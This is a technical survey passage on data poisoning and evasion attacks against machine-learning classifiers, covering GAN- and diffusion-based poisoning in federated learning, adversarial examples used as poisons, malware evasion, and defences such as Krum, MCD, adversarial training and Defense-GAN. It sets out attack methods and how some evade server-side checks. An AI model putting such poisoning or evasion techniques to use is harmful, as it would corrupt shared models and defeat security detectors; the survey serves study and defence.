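The constant $\kappa$, usually 0.2, is meant to weaken the discriminator so that the generator never learns to imitate well. Sun and colleagues derive that the generated distribution will be $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ times the genuine one. This cannot be right, because at $\kappa = 0.2$ the probabilities of all the generated images would add up to 67% instead of 100%. Substituting $u = (1+\kappa)D$ gives the formula of an ordinary GAN, whose optimum is exact imitation.

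Any effect of $\kappa$ must therefore come from training that stops short of the optimum. The experiments found that a larger $\kappa$ made the attack more damaging and easier to detect. Early stopping probably matters too, since the recommended 400 to 600 passes through the data are meant to leave the network only partly fitted.

VagueGAN trains its generator without using the shared model, and its loss has no attack term, so the attack relies entirely on noisy data harming learning. In the main experiments, 60 participants trained for 200 rounds, with ten chosen at random each round. When 30% of participants were malicious and the data was spread evenly, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 76.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of photographs, it fell from 49.3% to 29.4%.

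Adding heavy random noise to the genuine images reduced Mini-ImageNet accuracy to 36.2%, so the GAN did more harm than the noise. It is less clear how much of that harm is poisoning, because replacing all of a participant's images also deprives the shared model of genuine data. This loss matters most when there are many classes and few images of each. The comparison does not include participants who contribute nothing.

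### What the server can check

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. One such rule, Krum, gives each participant's model a score,

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the models closest to it. Krum keeps the model with the lowest score, and Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring ones. Other rules also consider direction. SignGuard groups updates by the direction of their changes and filters them by size, while LASA keeps only the largest changes in each update and then filters it layer by layer.

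These rules work best against updates that differ from the majority's, such as scaled-up ones. They work less well when honest participants have different kinds of data. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plots the models of 20 participants, three of them poisoned. The poisoned models stood apart when everyone had similar data. When the data differed, the honest models were so scattered that the poisoned ones were hard to identify, and a defence could mistake an honest participant with unusual data for an attacker.

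A consistency check compares each participant's updates with its earlier ones. Sun and colleagues designed one, MCD, after noticing that VagueGAN's updates varied too little. The server collects models over 80 rounds and compresses each to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the models differ most. It then calculates the average position of each participant's models and their average distance from it, called the footprint. Participants whose position or footprint differs too much from a trusted reference get a high abnormality score.

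Position alone was enough to identify the four PoisonGAN attackers in a test with 20 participants. They lay between 19.6 and 22.3 on the first axis, while everyone else lay between −6.6 and −2.1. VagueGAN's attackers were in the same area as the honest participants, but their footprints were smaller, at 0.92 to 1.35 compared with 3.29 to 8.33 for the rest.

The server removes any participant whose abnormality exceeds a chosen multiple, between one and three, of the median. A multiple of three would have removed only VagueGAN's four attackers, while a multiple of two would also have removed an honest participant. MCD needs at least one participant known to be honest, and the server can fill that role only if it has clean data. The attacker can influence the shared model for 80 rounds before the first check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might escape detection by varying VagueGAN's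 settings.

### PoiCGAN

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack meant to make the shared model misclassify one class with little effect on the others. The generator takes noise and the label of the target class $t$. During training, the discriminator treats real images of the source class $s$ labelled $t$ as genuine pairs. The generator therefore learns to produce images of the source class when given the target label, so its output is already mislabelled. From round 50 onwards, malicious participants train only on these images and send back the resulting weights.

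Real images of class $t$ also count as genuine under that label, so a perfectly trained generator would sometimes produce correctly labelled images. But Liu and colleagues deliberately stop training early. They found that longer training made the attack more successful up to a point, then less successful. They attribute the decline to near-perfect images turning the attack into ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more strongly with what honest participants are teaching the model.

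The tests used three industrial datasets and 20 participants, 40% of them malicious. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 84.0%, 15.6 to 30.8 percentage points higher than the rates of three earlier attacks that don't use a GAN. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97% as the improvement over those attacks. Average accuracy fell by about nine points to 85.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences, each on a different dataset. FLAME clusters updates, trims them and adds noise, and RLR adjusts the learning rate in response to unusual updates.

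| Defence | Dataset | Success of the other attacks | Success of PoiCGAN | Accuracy without attack or defence | Accuracy with PoiCGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | Power-line faults | 8.7–13.0% | 56.5% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| RLR | Steel defects | 25–55% | 70% | 94.4% | 77.3% |
| Krum | Material textures | 10–25% | 75% | 99.2% | 87.8% |

PoiCGAN got past all three defences more often than the other attacks did, but it was not always hard to notice. On the steel images, it reduced accuracy by 17 points, leaving it lower than any other attack did. The FLAME result is also imprecise, since 56.5%, 13.0% and 8.7% correspond to 13, 3 and 2 images out of 23.

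The share of attackers also makes the test unusually hard for defences that rely on an honest majority. Eight of the 20 participants were malicious, and the server used ten participants in each round. If it chose them at random, at least five of the ten would have been malicious in about a third of the rounds.

### PCDM and the uniformity of GAN output

*PCDM* (May 2026) comes from the group that created VagueGAN and replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which the malicious participant trains on its own labelled images. PCDM removes noise in about 20 large steps instead of the usual thousand or so, which leaves some noise in the images, and it adds a random "poisoning vector" that distorts them further. As with VagueGAN, the participant then trains on the generated images instead of its genuine data and sends the resulting weights to the server.

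The table gives the shared model's accuracy when 5% or 30% of participants were malicious and the data was spread evenly.

| Dataset | No attack | VagueGAN, 5% | PCDM, 5% | VagueGAN, 30% | PCDM, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
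| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 37.3% |

PCDM usually did slightly more harm than VagueGAN. On CIFAR-100, however, VagueGAN did more harm in four of the eight combinations of attacker share and data distribution, which contradicts the paper's claim that PCDM is consistently better.

The comparison may also mix results from different experimental setups. All the figures for the older attacks match those in the group's 2024 paper after rounding, but that paper describes 60 participants with 10 chosen per round, while *PCDM* describes 100 with 20 chosen. Either one description is wrong or the group reused results from a different experiment.

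*PCDM* argues that GAN output is too uniform and that this exposes the attack. It attributes the uniformity to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Its evidence is a plot of compressed model updates, in which VagueGAN's updates form a small clump among the honest ones, while PCDM's spread out as widely as the honest ones. The footprints measured for MCD are better evidence because they give a clear numerical difference between attackers and honest participants.

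Both sets of measurements describe models, however, so they are only indirect evidence of mode collapse, which is a claim about images. There are other possible explanations. For example, vague images might be easy to fit, so training on them would change the weights less from round to round. The attackers in these tests also kept using output from the same trained GAN, so the finding that VagueGAN was too consistent may not apply to GANs in general. The group was also comparing a new method with its own older one, and no independent test supports the result.

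*PCDM* reports how eight detection methods performed on Fashion-MNIST. Four (PCA, UMAP, K-Means and FedDMC) look for models that lie far from the others or form separate clusters. CONTRA and DnC compare the directions of updates, LoMar compares how densely they are packed, and MCD checks consistency. As a group, the methods detected label flipping easily, noisy data less reliably and generated data poorly. MCD did better than the others against noise and GANs, but it did not detect PCDM effectively.

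The paper's detection score gives 60% of the weight to finding attackers and 40% to keeping honest participants. A method that removed every participant would score 60 out of 100, so a moderate score is not evidence of useful detection.

The next table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server used robust aggregation against PCDM. These tests used a larger model, so the starting accuracies are higher.

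| Aggregation | CIFAR-10, no attackers | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attackers | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

*PCDM* concludes that the attack is a substantial threat to all these defences, but the results are more mixed. LASA reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 from 10.7 points to 2.8. Multi-Krum lost at most two points to the attack, but it was so inaccurate without attackers that plain averaging did better even when 30% of participants were malicious. The test included no other attack, so it cannot show that PCDM evades these rules better than VagueGAN or label flipping.

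### Generating the update itself

PoisonGAN, VagueGAN, PoiCGAN and PCDM all generate data that the participant must still train on. Zhang and colleagues (not the group that invented PoisonGAN) instead used a GAN to generate model parameters. They simulated a mobile network in which 20 small base stations learn when to switch off to save energy, with a larger station acting as the server.

The attacker needs no training data of its own. It receives the shared model each round and saves it as a genuine example for the discriminator. One example per round is very few for training a generator to produce all of the model's thousands of weights, so the generator produces only the last layer's weights, of which there are about a hundred. The attacker also trains an autoencoder on the saved examples and uses half of it as the generator's starting point.

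Once the generator can imitate genuine parameters, the attacker feeds it noise from a different distribution. The resulting parameters should still look genuine but no longer work properly. The attacker replaces the last layer of the latest shared model with them and sends the model back. This generator imitates the parameters themselves, which are what the server inspects, whereas an image generator can influence them only indirectly.

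With three of the 20 stations malicious, the parameter-generating attack reduced the network's data throughput by 36.5% and its energy efficiency by 28.7%. Poisoning the stations' data reduced throughput by 10.2% and efficiency by 3.9%, but it altered only about 5% of the records, so the comparison does not show that generating parameters is more effective in general.

A simpler attack without a GAN did much more damage, reducing throughput by 69.3% and energy efficiency by 79.5%. It optimised the weights of the malicious stations' models directly, using the familiar combination of an attack term, which rewarded bad decisions, and a realism term, which penalised distance from the shared model. The GAN's loss has no attack term, so its output disturbs the shared model without pushing it towards the worst decisions.

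Krum gave almost no protection against the generated parameters, possibly because the GAN learns from shared models, which are averages. Its output could therefore lie closer to the centre than the honest models do, and Krum selects the most central model.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed two defences. In the first, an autoencoder learns what typical models look like and rejects those it cannot reconstruct well, which helped somewhat. In the second, each station keeps its own model and learns from the shared one only when the two make similar enough decisions. This restored throughput and energy efficiency to about 95% of their normal levels without identifying the attackers.

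The second defence has a proven limit on how often an attack can cause a wrong decision. But the proof assumes that each station can learn the best decisions from its own data alone, in which case it would have little need for federated learning.

### How many participants could be malicious?

The assumed shares of compromised participants range from 5% to 40%. Whether they are realistic depends on who takes part. One compromised member is 5% of a group of 20 factories, but an attacker would need 50,000 devices to reach 5% of a million phones. Zhang and colleagues expect the number of attackers to be low in practice because attacks are costly, though they don't estimate the cost.

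Instead of compromising real devices, an attacker may be able to register fake participants. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* reports that attacks with fake participants can greatly reduce a shared model's accuracy and describes an example in which two were enough. Whether an attacker can do this depends on how carefully the server controls who can join.

Lower shares of malicious participants are more plausible in large systems, and at those levels general poisoning does little. With 5% of participants malicious, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Only three of the 60 participants were attackers, so a random selection of ten would include no attackers in 57% of rounds. The larger loss of 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 shows that harder tasks are more vulnerable.

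Backdoors need fewer attackers, because the shared model has to change only on inputs that carry the trigger. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* reports that a very small proportion of participants can implant a backdoor if they repeat the attack over many rounds.

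## Whether examples made for one attack work for the other

A backdoor generator serves both attacks because the attacker trains it for both. The effect of adding adversarial examples made only for evasion to a training set is less obvious. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested this on images in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, using a gradient search, not a GAN, to make the examples.

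### Adversarial images as training data

Fowl and colleagues first trained a classifier on clean images and froze its weights, $\theta_c$. They call this classifier the crafting model. They then altered every image $x_i$ in the training set to raise the crafting model's loss on the correct label $y_i$:

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i J(\theta_c, x_i + \delta_i, y_i), \quad \text{where no pixel changes by more than } \epsilon.$$

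This method is an ordinary evasion attack, without the nested optimization that poisoning normally requires. It altered the images using projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack much like I-FGSM. Every altered image kept its original label, and new networks were then trained from scratch on the altered set.

Training on a version of CIFAR-10 altered in 250 steps, with changes limited to 8 levels out of 255, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Three of the four other architectures tested also fell below 10%, and VGG19 reached 10.98%. The table compares this result with those of other changes to the whole training set under the same limit.

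| Change to the training images | ResNet-18 accuracy on clean test images |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog (makes training gradients vanish) | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| The generator of Feng and colleagues | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

The adversarial examples outperformed all four of the methods designed for poisoning. The 6.25% slightly overstates how well this attack usually works, because its results vary from run to run and Fowl and colleagues report one of their better altered datasets. A more stable version, which pushes all the images of each class towards one particular wrong class, reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 7.25%. On ImageNet, this class-targeted version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted one reduced it only to 36.63%, perhaps because it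 pushed the images into too few of the 1,000 classes.

Not every kind of adversarial example makes a strong poison. FGSM examples left the ResNet-18 with 76.35% accuracy, and examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss left it with 48.40%. When the model used to craft the examples had been adversarially trained, the victim still reached 81.79%. Error-minimising noise makes images easier to classify, so it should be useless for evasion, yet it was the second-strongest poison in the table.

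### Features of the wrong class

Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only four points, which suggests that the altered images were not useless for training simply because they were unlike normal photographs. The victim model also learned the altered images, classifying 99.99% of them as labelled. It classified only 6.16% of the same training images correctly without the alteration, so ordinary photographs had in effect become adversarial examples for it.

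Fowl and colleagues explain this by the features that the attack adds to an image. When the attack pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat", it adds features that networks use to recognise cats but people cannot see. The picture is still labelled "dog", so the victim learns to associate these features with dogs and later classifies real cats as dogs. The victim's mistakes on clean images followed the same class-by-class pattern as the attack. Accuracy can fall below chance because the victim has learned a systematic error.

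To test the explanation, they gave each altered image the label that the crafting model assigned to it, so the altered dog was labeled a cat. These labels look wrong to a person, but a ResNet-18 trained on the relabeled images classified 78.98% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 75.69% when the labels were the crafting model's full set of probabilities.

The new labels could have helped even if the images contained nothing useful, because they reflect the crafting model's decision boundaries. Fowl and colleagues tested this by having the crafting model label photographs of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these labeled photographs reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is three times chance, so the labels carry some information, but most of the recovery must have come from the images.

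In a further test, they removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled training set. A network trained on the remaining pictures could still recognise cats. It had learned to do so from pictures of another class that the attack had pushed towards "cat".

Relabelling is not a practical defence. The victim would need the crafting model, and anyone who can train that already has the clean data.

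### Mixing altered and clean images

These results depend on altering the whole training set. Fowl and colleagues also trained on a mix of altered and clean images and compared the result with training on the clean images alone.

| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, clean and altered | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, clean and altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
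| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

On CIFAR-10, making 10% of the images clean raised accuracy from 6.25% to 85.34%. The network can learn the ordinary features of each class from the clean images, and the altered ones barely affect it. Fowl and colleagues count the poison as effective if adding it to the clean images does not significantly improve accuracy over training on the clean images alone. By that standard it works in most of the cases in their table, though with 10% clean data it raised accuracy by about three points on both datasets.

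This is a reasonable standard for an owner who wants to make their own photographs worthless to others. But the same table shows a failure for an attacker who wants to damage someone else's model. Altering 20% of CIFAR-10 would reduce accuracy from 94.56% to 93.65%, and most of that loss would come from the smaller number of clean images.

The damage seems to depend on the share of each class that is altered. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered the photographs of only 50 people out of 10,575, and accuracy on those 50 fell from 86% to 8%. The altered images were a tiny part of the dataset, but the model had no clean photographs of those people to learn from.

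The one-feature classifier from the worked example behaves similarly if it assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearer. Moving every training point 2.5 units towards the other class puts A's mean at 0.5 and B's at −0.5, so the classifier misclassifies 97.7% of clean inputs. If half the points stay where they were, the means are −0.75 and 0.75, and accuracy returns to normal.

### Why adversarial training has the opposite effect

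Adversarial training also uses correctly labelled adversarial examples, yet it makes a model more robust. It does so by generating new examples against the current model as training proceeds. Poisoned images stay the same throughout training, so the victim model can learn their alterations as if they were features of the labelled class.

*Better Safe Than Sorry*, published earlier the same year, had argued that adversarial training can defend against altered training data. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this for their own attack, with accuracy recovering to 83.01%. Each altered image is within 8 levels of its original, so a model that gives the same label to everything within that distance will also label the original correctly. Accuracy was still more than 11 points lower than with normal training on clean data. The drop can be larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50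 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training, even on clean data.

### Adversarial programs as training data

Kozák and Jureček reused adversarial examples in the same way for Windows programs, with much weaker results. They altered malware until a detector classified it as harmless, and harmless programs until a detector flagged them as malware. None of the tools they used was a GAN. Some used gradients, one used a genetic algorithm, and others chose from a list of edits meant to keep the program working.

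The tools attacked either MalConv, a neural network, or GBDT, a detector that combines many decision trees. Kozák and Jureček then added the altered files to the training data of a new GBDT detector and measured how much malware it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files. With clean training data, it caught 62.44% of the malware. The table gives the results at a contamination rate of 10%.

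| Tool (detector attacked) | Evasion, harmless files | Evasion, malware | Malware caught after adding harmless files | Malware caught after adding malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMG-random (GBDT) | 30.3% | 36.1% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| MAB-Malware (GBDT) | 84.1% | 74.8% | 61.9% | 60.4% |
| MAB-Malware (MalConv) | 65.0% | 91.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| FGSM (MalConv) | 31.0% | 42.2% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
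| GAMMA (MalConv) | 16.3% | 36.3% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| PartialDOS (MalConv) | 71.9% | 93.1% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| FullDOS (MalConv) | 97.6% | 56.0% | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| ExtendDOS (MalConv) | 96.8% | 43.5% | 63.7% | 61.6% |

The highest evasion rate was 97.6%, for harmless files that a detector flagged as malware. The highest rate for malware that got past a detector was 93.1%.

Success at evasion barely predicts damage as poison. FullDOS and ExtendDOS both got about 97% of their harmless files flagged, but poisoning with FullDOS lowered the share of malware the retrained detector caught by 2.9 percentage points, while ExtendDOS raised it by 1.3. Across all 16 sets of files, the correlation between the evasion rate and the share of malware caught after poisoning is about −0.03. The effects are small and the training set had only 2,000 files, so much of the variation could be chance.

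Kozák and Jureček also had few harmless programs to work with, and they acknowledge that the resulting detector performed poorly even without poison. In a larger test, with 30,000 training files and altered files from all the tools combined, the detector caught 83.9% of malware when the poison consisted of harmless files and 86.1% when it consisted of malware. Altered harmless files seem to weaken the detector slightly more than altered malware does, but only by one to two points across the false-positive rates tested.

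### What could reconcile the results

The share of altered data is probably the main reason for the difference. Fowl and colleagues also found little damage when most of the training set was clean. The contamination in the malware tests may have been lower than stated. Kozák and Jureček define contamination as a share of the whole training set, but at their maximum of 100%, altered files replaced only one of the two classes, which is half the set. A stated 10% would then be 100 files out of 2,000, or 5%.

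The labels probably don't explain the difference, because the altered programs appear to have kept their true labels, as the altered images did. If so, adding them to the training data was also a small amount of adversarial training, and the new detector may have become better at catching altered files. The test could not show this because it measured detection only on genuine files.

The type of data may matter too. PGD can slightly change every pixel, and the victim receives exactly those pixels. The malware tools change particular parts of a file, but the GBDT detector receives only a summary of the file in 2,381 numbers. A change that fools MalConv, which was not trained on that summary, may hardly affect those numbers.

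Kozák and Jureček list this mismatch between detectors as a limitation, since six of their eight combinations of tool and target had MalConv as the target. It was probably not the main problem, because the new detector caught 61.6% of malware on average after poisoning with files made against GBDT, the same as with files made against MalConv. However, one of the two GBDT tools made its edits at random, so this is a weak test of a well-matched attack.

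### Why the best surrogate differs

Demontis and colleagues explain more generally when a mismatch between models matters. They tested how evasion and poisoning attacks transfer from one model to another, again without a GAN, but did not reuse examples made for one attack in the other.

For a small change of length $\epsilon$ made against a surrogate, they estimate that the victim's loss rises by

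$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\nabla_x J$ is the victim's input gradient and $\varphi$ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. A victim with large gradients is easier to attack, and a surrogate is more useful if its gradient points the same way. It also helps if the surrogate's loss changes little when it trains on a different sample of the same data, because the attack is then less likely to exploit a quirk of one particular model.

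The same formula works for poisoning if $J$ is instead the loss on clean validation data after training. An evasion example should therefore work as poison to the extent that the evasion and poisoning gradients point the same way. The two gradients can differ even within one model, because only the poisoning gradient passes through training.

In the experiments, the best surrogates for evasion were simple models with strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. For poisoning, the best surrogate usually had about the same regularisation as the victim. An attacker who builds one surrogate for both attacks may therefore have to compromise. The poisoning finding fits the poor results Fowl and colleagues had with an adversarially trained crafting model, whose gradients probably differed too much from those of normally trained victims. But normally trained crafting models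 with other architectures still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to between 9.7% and 18.5%.

A model can also be vulnerable to one attack and resistant to the other. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues found that small changes easily fooled random forests. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. But the forests were quite robust to poisoning, possibly because they could fit the poisoned examples without changing their predictions on other inputs. The same flexibility may have helped GBDT, a different kind of tree model, in the malware tests.

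### Changing the input and the model together

An attacker who controls both the model and its input can use the same example in training and at the time of the attack. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this without a GAN. For an input $x$ and a chosen wrong class $t$, their attack minimises

$$J(\theta, x, t) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta).$$

The term $\ell_f$ measures how far the input has moved from the original, and $\ell_s$ measures how much the model's outputs on other inputs have changed. The attack alternates between altering the input with PGD and retraining the model on ordinary data mixed with many copies of the altered input, labelled $t$. The altered input is therefore both an adversarial example and a mislabelled poisoning point.

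Changing the input and the model together was much more effective than changing either alone. Pang and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, limiting each change to a fifth of its normalised maximum. Changing only the input gave the wrong class a probability of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave it about 0.4. Changing both raised the probability above 0.8.

They explain that for an unaltered input to be misclassified, the model's decision boundary has to bulge outwards far enough to enclose it, and everything else inside the bulge also gets the wrong label. If the input moves part of the way towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter. In a space with many dimensions, the bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height, so a small change to the input prevents a lot of collateral damage. On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the maximum input change removed more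 than 48% of that damage.

Adversarial training after the attack did not reliably remove the weakness. On the skin photographs, it kept the success rate of ordinary PGD attacks below 40%, even with changes of up to 0.03. The joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes of at most 0.001. This limit is 30 times smaller, although Pang and colleagues describe it as two orders of magnitude smaller.

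Pang and colleagues study an attacker with far more power than one who can only add files to a dataset. They assume that the victim adopts a model the attacker has already altered, and up to half of each training batch can be copies of the altered input. Trigger generators normally rely on the same kind of access.

### Evidence from GANs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one GAN and used its output both to evade a finished model and to poison a new one. Recent work on network intrusion detection treats the uses separately. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a GAN that changes the alterable features of malicious traffic until a detector labels it harmless. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, covers both GANs that generate extra training data to improve detectors and GANs that help traffic evade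 them.

Hu and Tan came closest to testing this with a GAN when they retrained a random forest on MalGAN's evasion examples as a defence. Like Kozák and Jureček's malware results, theirs show that evasion examples do not automatically cause serious poisoning, though Hu and Tan were not trying to do damage.

pGAN's poison should also work as evasion against the classifier that its generator trains against, at least until that classifier retrains, but the published tests measure only the damage after training.

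Whether AdvGAN's images would poison a model as well as PGD's is an open question. A trained generator could alter a large dataset quickly, which would help when the attack requires changing every image. However, AdvGAN's attack term is usually the Carlini-Wagner logit gap. Fowl and colleagues got much weaker poison from the Carlini-Wagner loss than from ordinary PGD, so AdvGAN's images may also contain too little of the wrong class to mislead a model trained on them.

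## Defences and evidence of use outside the laboratory

A defender can strengthen the finished model, clean each input before the model classifies it, screen the training data, or limit what an attacker can query and edit. Researchers have used GANs for all of these except limiting access.

### Adversarial training with a generator

Adversarial training makes examples that fool the current model, gives them their correct labels and trains on them. It solves

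$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The inner part is an ordinary evasion attack, so a generator can supply the change $\delta$. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, built such a system before AdvGAN existed. Their generator receives $\Delta$, the gradient of the classifier's probability for the correct class with respect to the image, and outputs a perturbation $G(\Delta)$. It minimises

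$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class $y$ and $c_g$ is a weight. This is an attack term plus a penalty on size, much like AdvGAN's loss without the discriminator. The classifier gives equal weight to its loss on the original image and its loss on the altered one, both labelled $y$. The two networks take turns, one step each.

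The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Dropout (switches off random units during training) | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| Adversarial training, best fast-gradient version | 78.12% | 45.67% |
| Adversarial training with the generator | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Generator and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

The generator improved the classifier's accuracy even on unperturbed inputs, but Lee and colleagues deliberately chose a small network, which leaves more room for improvement, and trained it without most of the usual aids. Their evidence on robustness is more limited. The classifier withstood a one-step gradient attack better than a network trained on fast-gradient examples did, but they tested no iterative attack. Training also took three to four times as long as fast-gradient adversarial training.

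It is unclear how much the generator learned. Lee and colleagues say the generator stays near its best solution if the classifier changes slowly enough, yet they set the generator's learning rate a thousand times lower than the classifier's. The generator's weights probably changed very little, although its output could still follow the classifier because it receives a new gradient for every image.

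In *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019), PGD makes the adversarial examples, and the generator only supplies extra images of each class. Liu and Hsieh had noticed that adversarial training makes a network stable around its training images but much less so around test images. The extra images should cover more of the space between the training images. The discriminator doubles as the classifier, and a final stage trains it for classification alone, on attacked versions of both real and generated images.

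On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack stayed at about 81%. When PGD could change each pixel by about 10 levels out of 255, accuracy was 30.25% with the GAN and 23.58% for adversarial training without it. At 5 levels, the figures were 57.43% and 53.74%. On 143 ImageNet classes, the GAN raised accuracy under attack by 5 to 7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points, from 20.05% to 32.4%, so much of the benefit there probably came from better learning in general.

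### Robust training in 2026

Current robust training still uses the idea behind Rob-GAN, but without a GAN. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe the leading method in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. It uses PGD to create the attacks and a diffusion model to create the additional images. They also add a term that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards those that a diffusion model computes for the original. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with changes of up to 8 levels. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks.

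| Synthetic images | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with the added term | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The networks trained on larger sets also trained for longer, and those in the last two rows were of a different type, so the synthetic images do not explain the whole improvement. The added term accounts for less than one percentage point here and about two for one of the ImageNet networks, which reached 56.42% under changes of up to 4 levels.

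The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a slightly better CIFAR-10 model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that this model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attacker with full access to the model can therefore still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

Bunzel also measured how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images when they are made robust, which papers on the subject rarely report. He compared robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architecture. Under the usual per-pixel limits, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. For a company that rarely faces attacks, the extra errors could easily do more harm than the attacks would.

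More data will not close the gap completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people and may no longer have a correct label.

All these figures also depend on the perturbation budget. Adversarial training stopped most of AdvGAN's attacks but gave little protection against Song and colleagues' unrestricted images, which are generated without one.

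### Training an attack detector on generated samples

A defender can also use generated attacks to train a separate detector. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) does this for attacks on the processor. The best-known examples, Spectre and Meltdown, let an attacker read secret data from traces left by work that the processor does in advance and then discards. Full protection slows the machine considerably, so EVAX turns it on only when a small neural network in the hardware detects an attack.

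The detector reads counters of events inside the processor. A GAN generates new combinations of counter values that resemble attacks, and the detector trains on those that would have fooled it. This moves its decision boundary further from the known attacks. An attacker can respond by disguising the attack more heavily, but the data has to leak in the very short time before the processor discards the work. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues argue that too much disguise stops the attack from working.

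Hu and Tan's malware detector had no such advantage, because nothing limited how many features MalGAN could add.

Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues report that their detector raises four false alarms per million instructions. Turning protection on only when needed reduced the slowdown caused by the InvisiSpec defence from 27% to 1.26%, and the slowdown caused by fencing from 74% to about 3.5%. They also report that their detector was 10.8% more accurate than the previous best on types of attack it had not seen.

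EVAX's samples are lists of counter values, not programs. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues present this as a safety feature because nobody can turn the samples back into attack code. The same gap between feature space and problem space weakens MalGAN as an attack, but it matters much less to a defender. A sample that no program could produce is useless to an attacker, but training a detector on it does no harm unless it shifts the decision boundary so that the detector flags ordinary programs as attacks.

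### Defense-GAN

Adversarial training has to be done again for every new model. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed leaving the classifier alone and changing what it receives. They train a GAN on clean images only. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence searches for the noise input whose generated image is closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and the classifier labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator can produce only clean-looking images, the adversarial pattern should disappear. The method works with any classifier and does not need to know how the attack was made.

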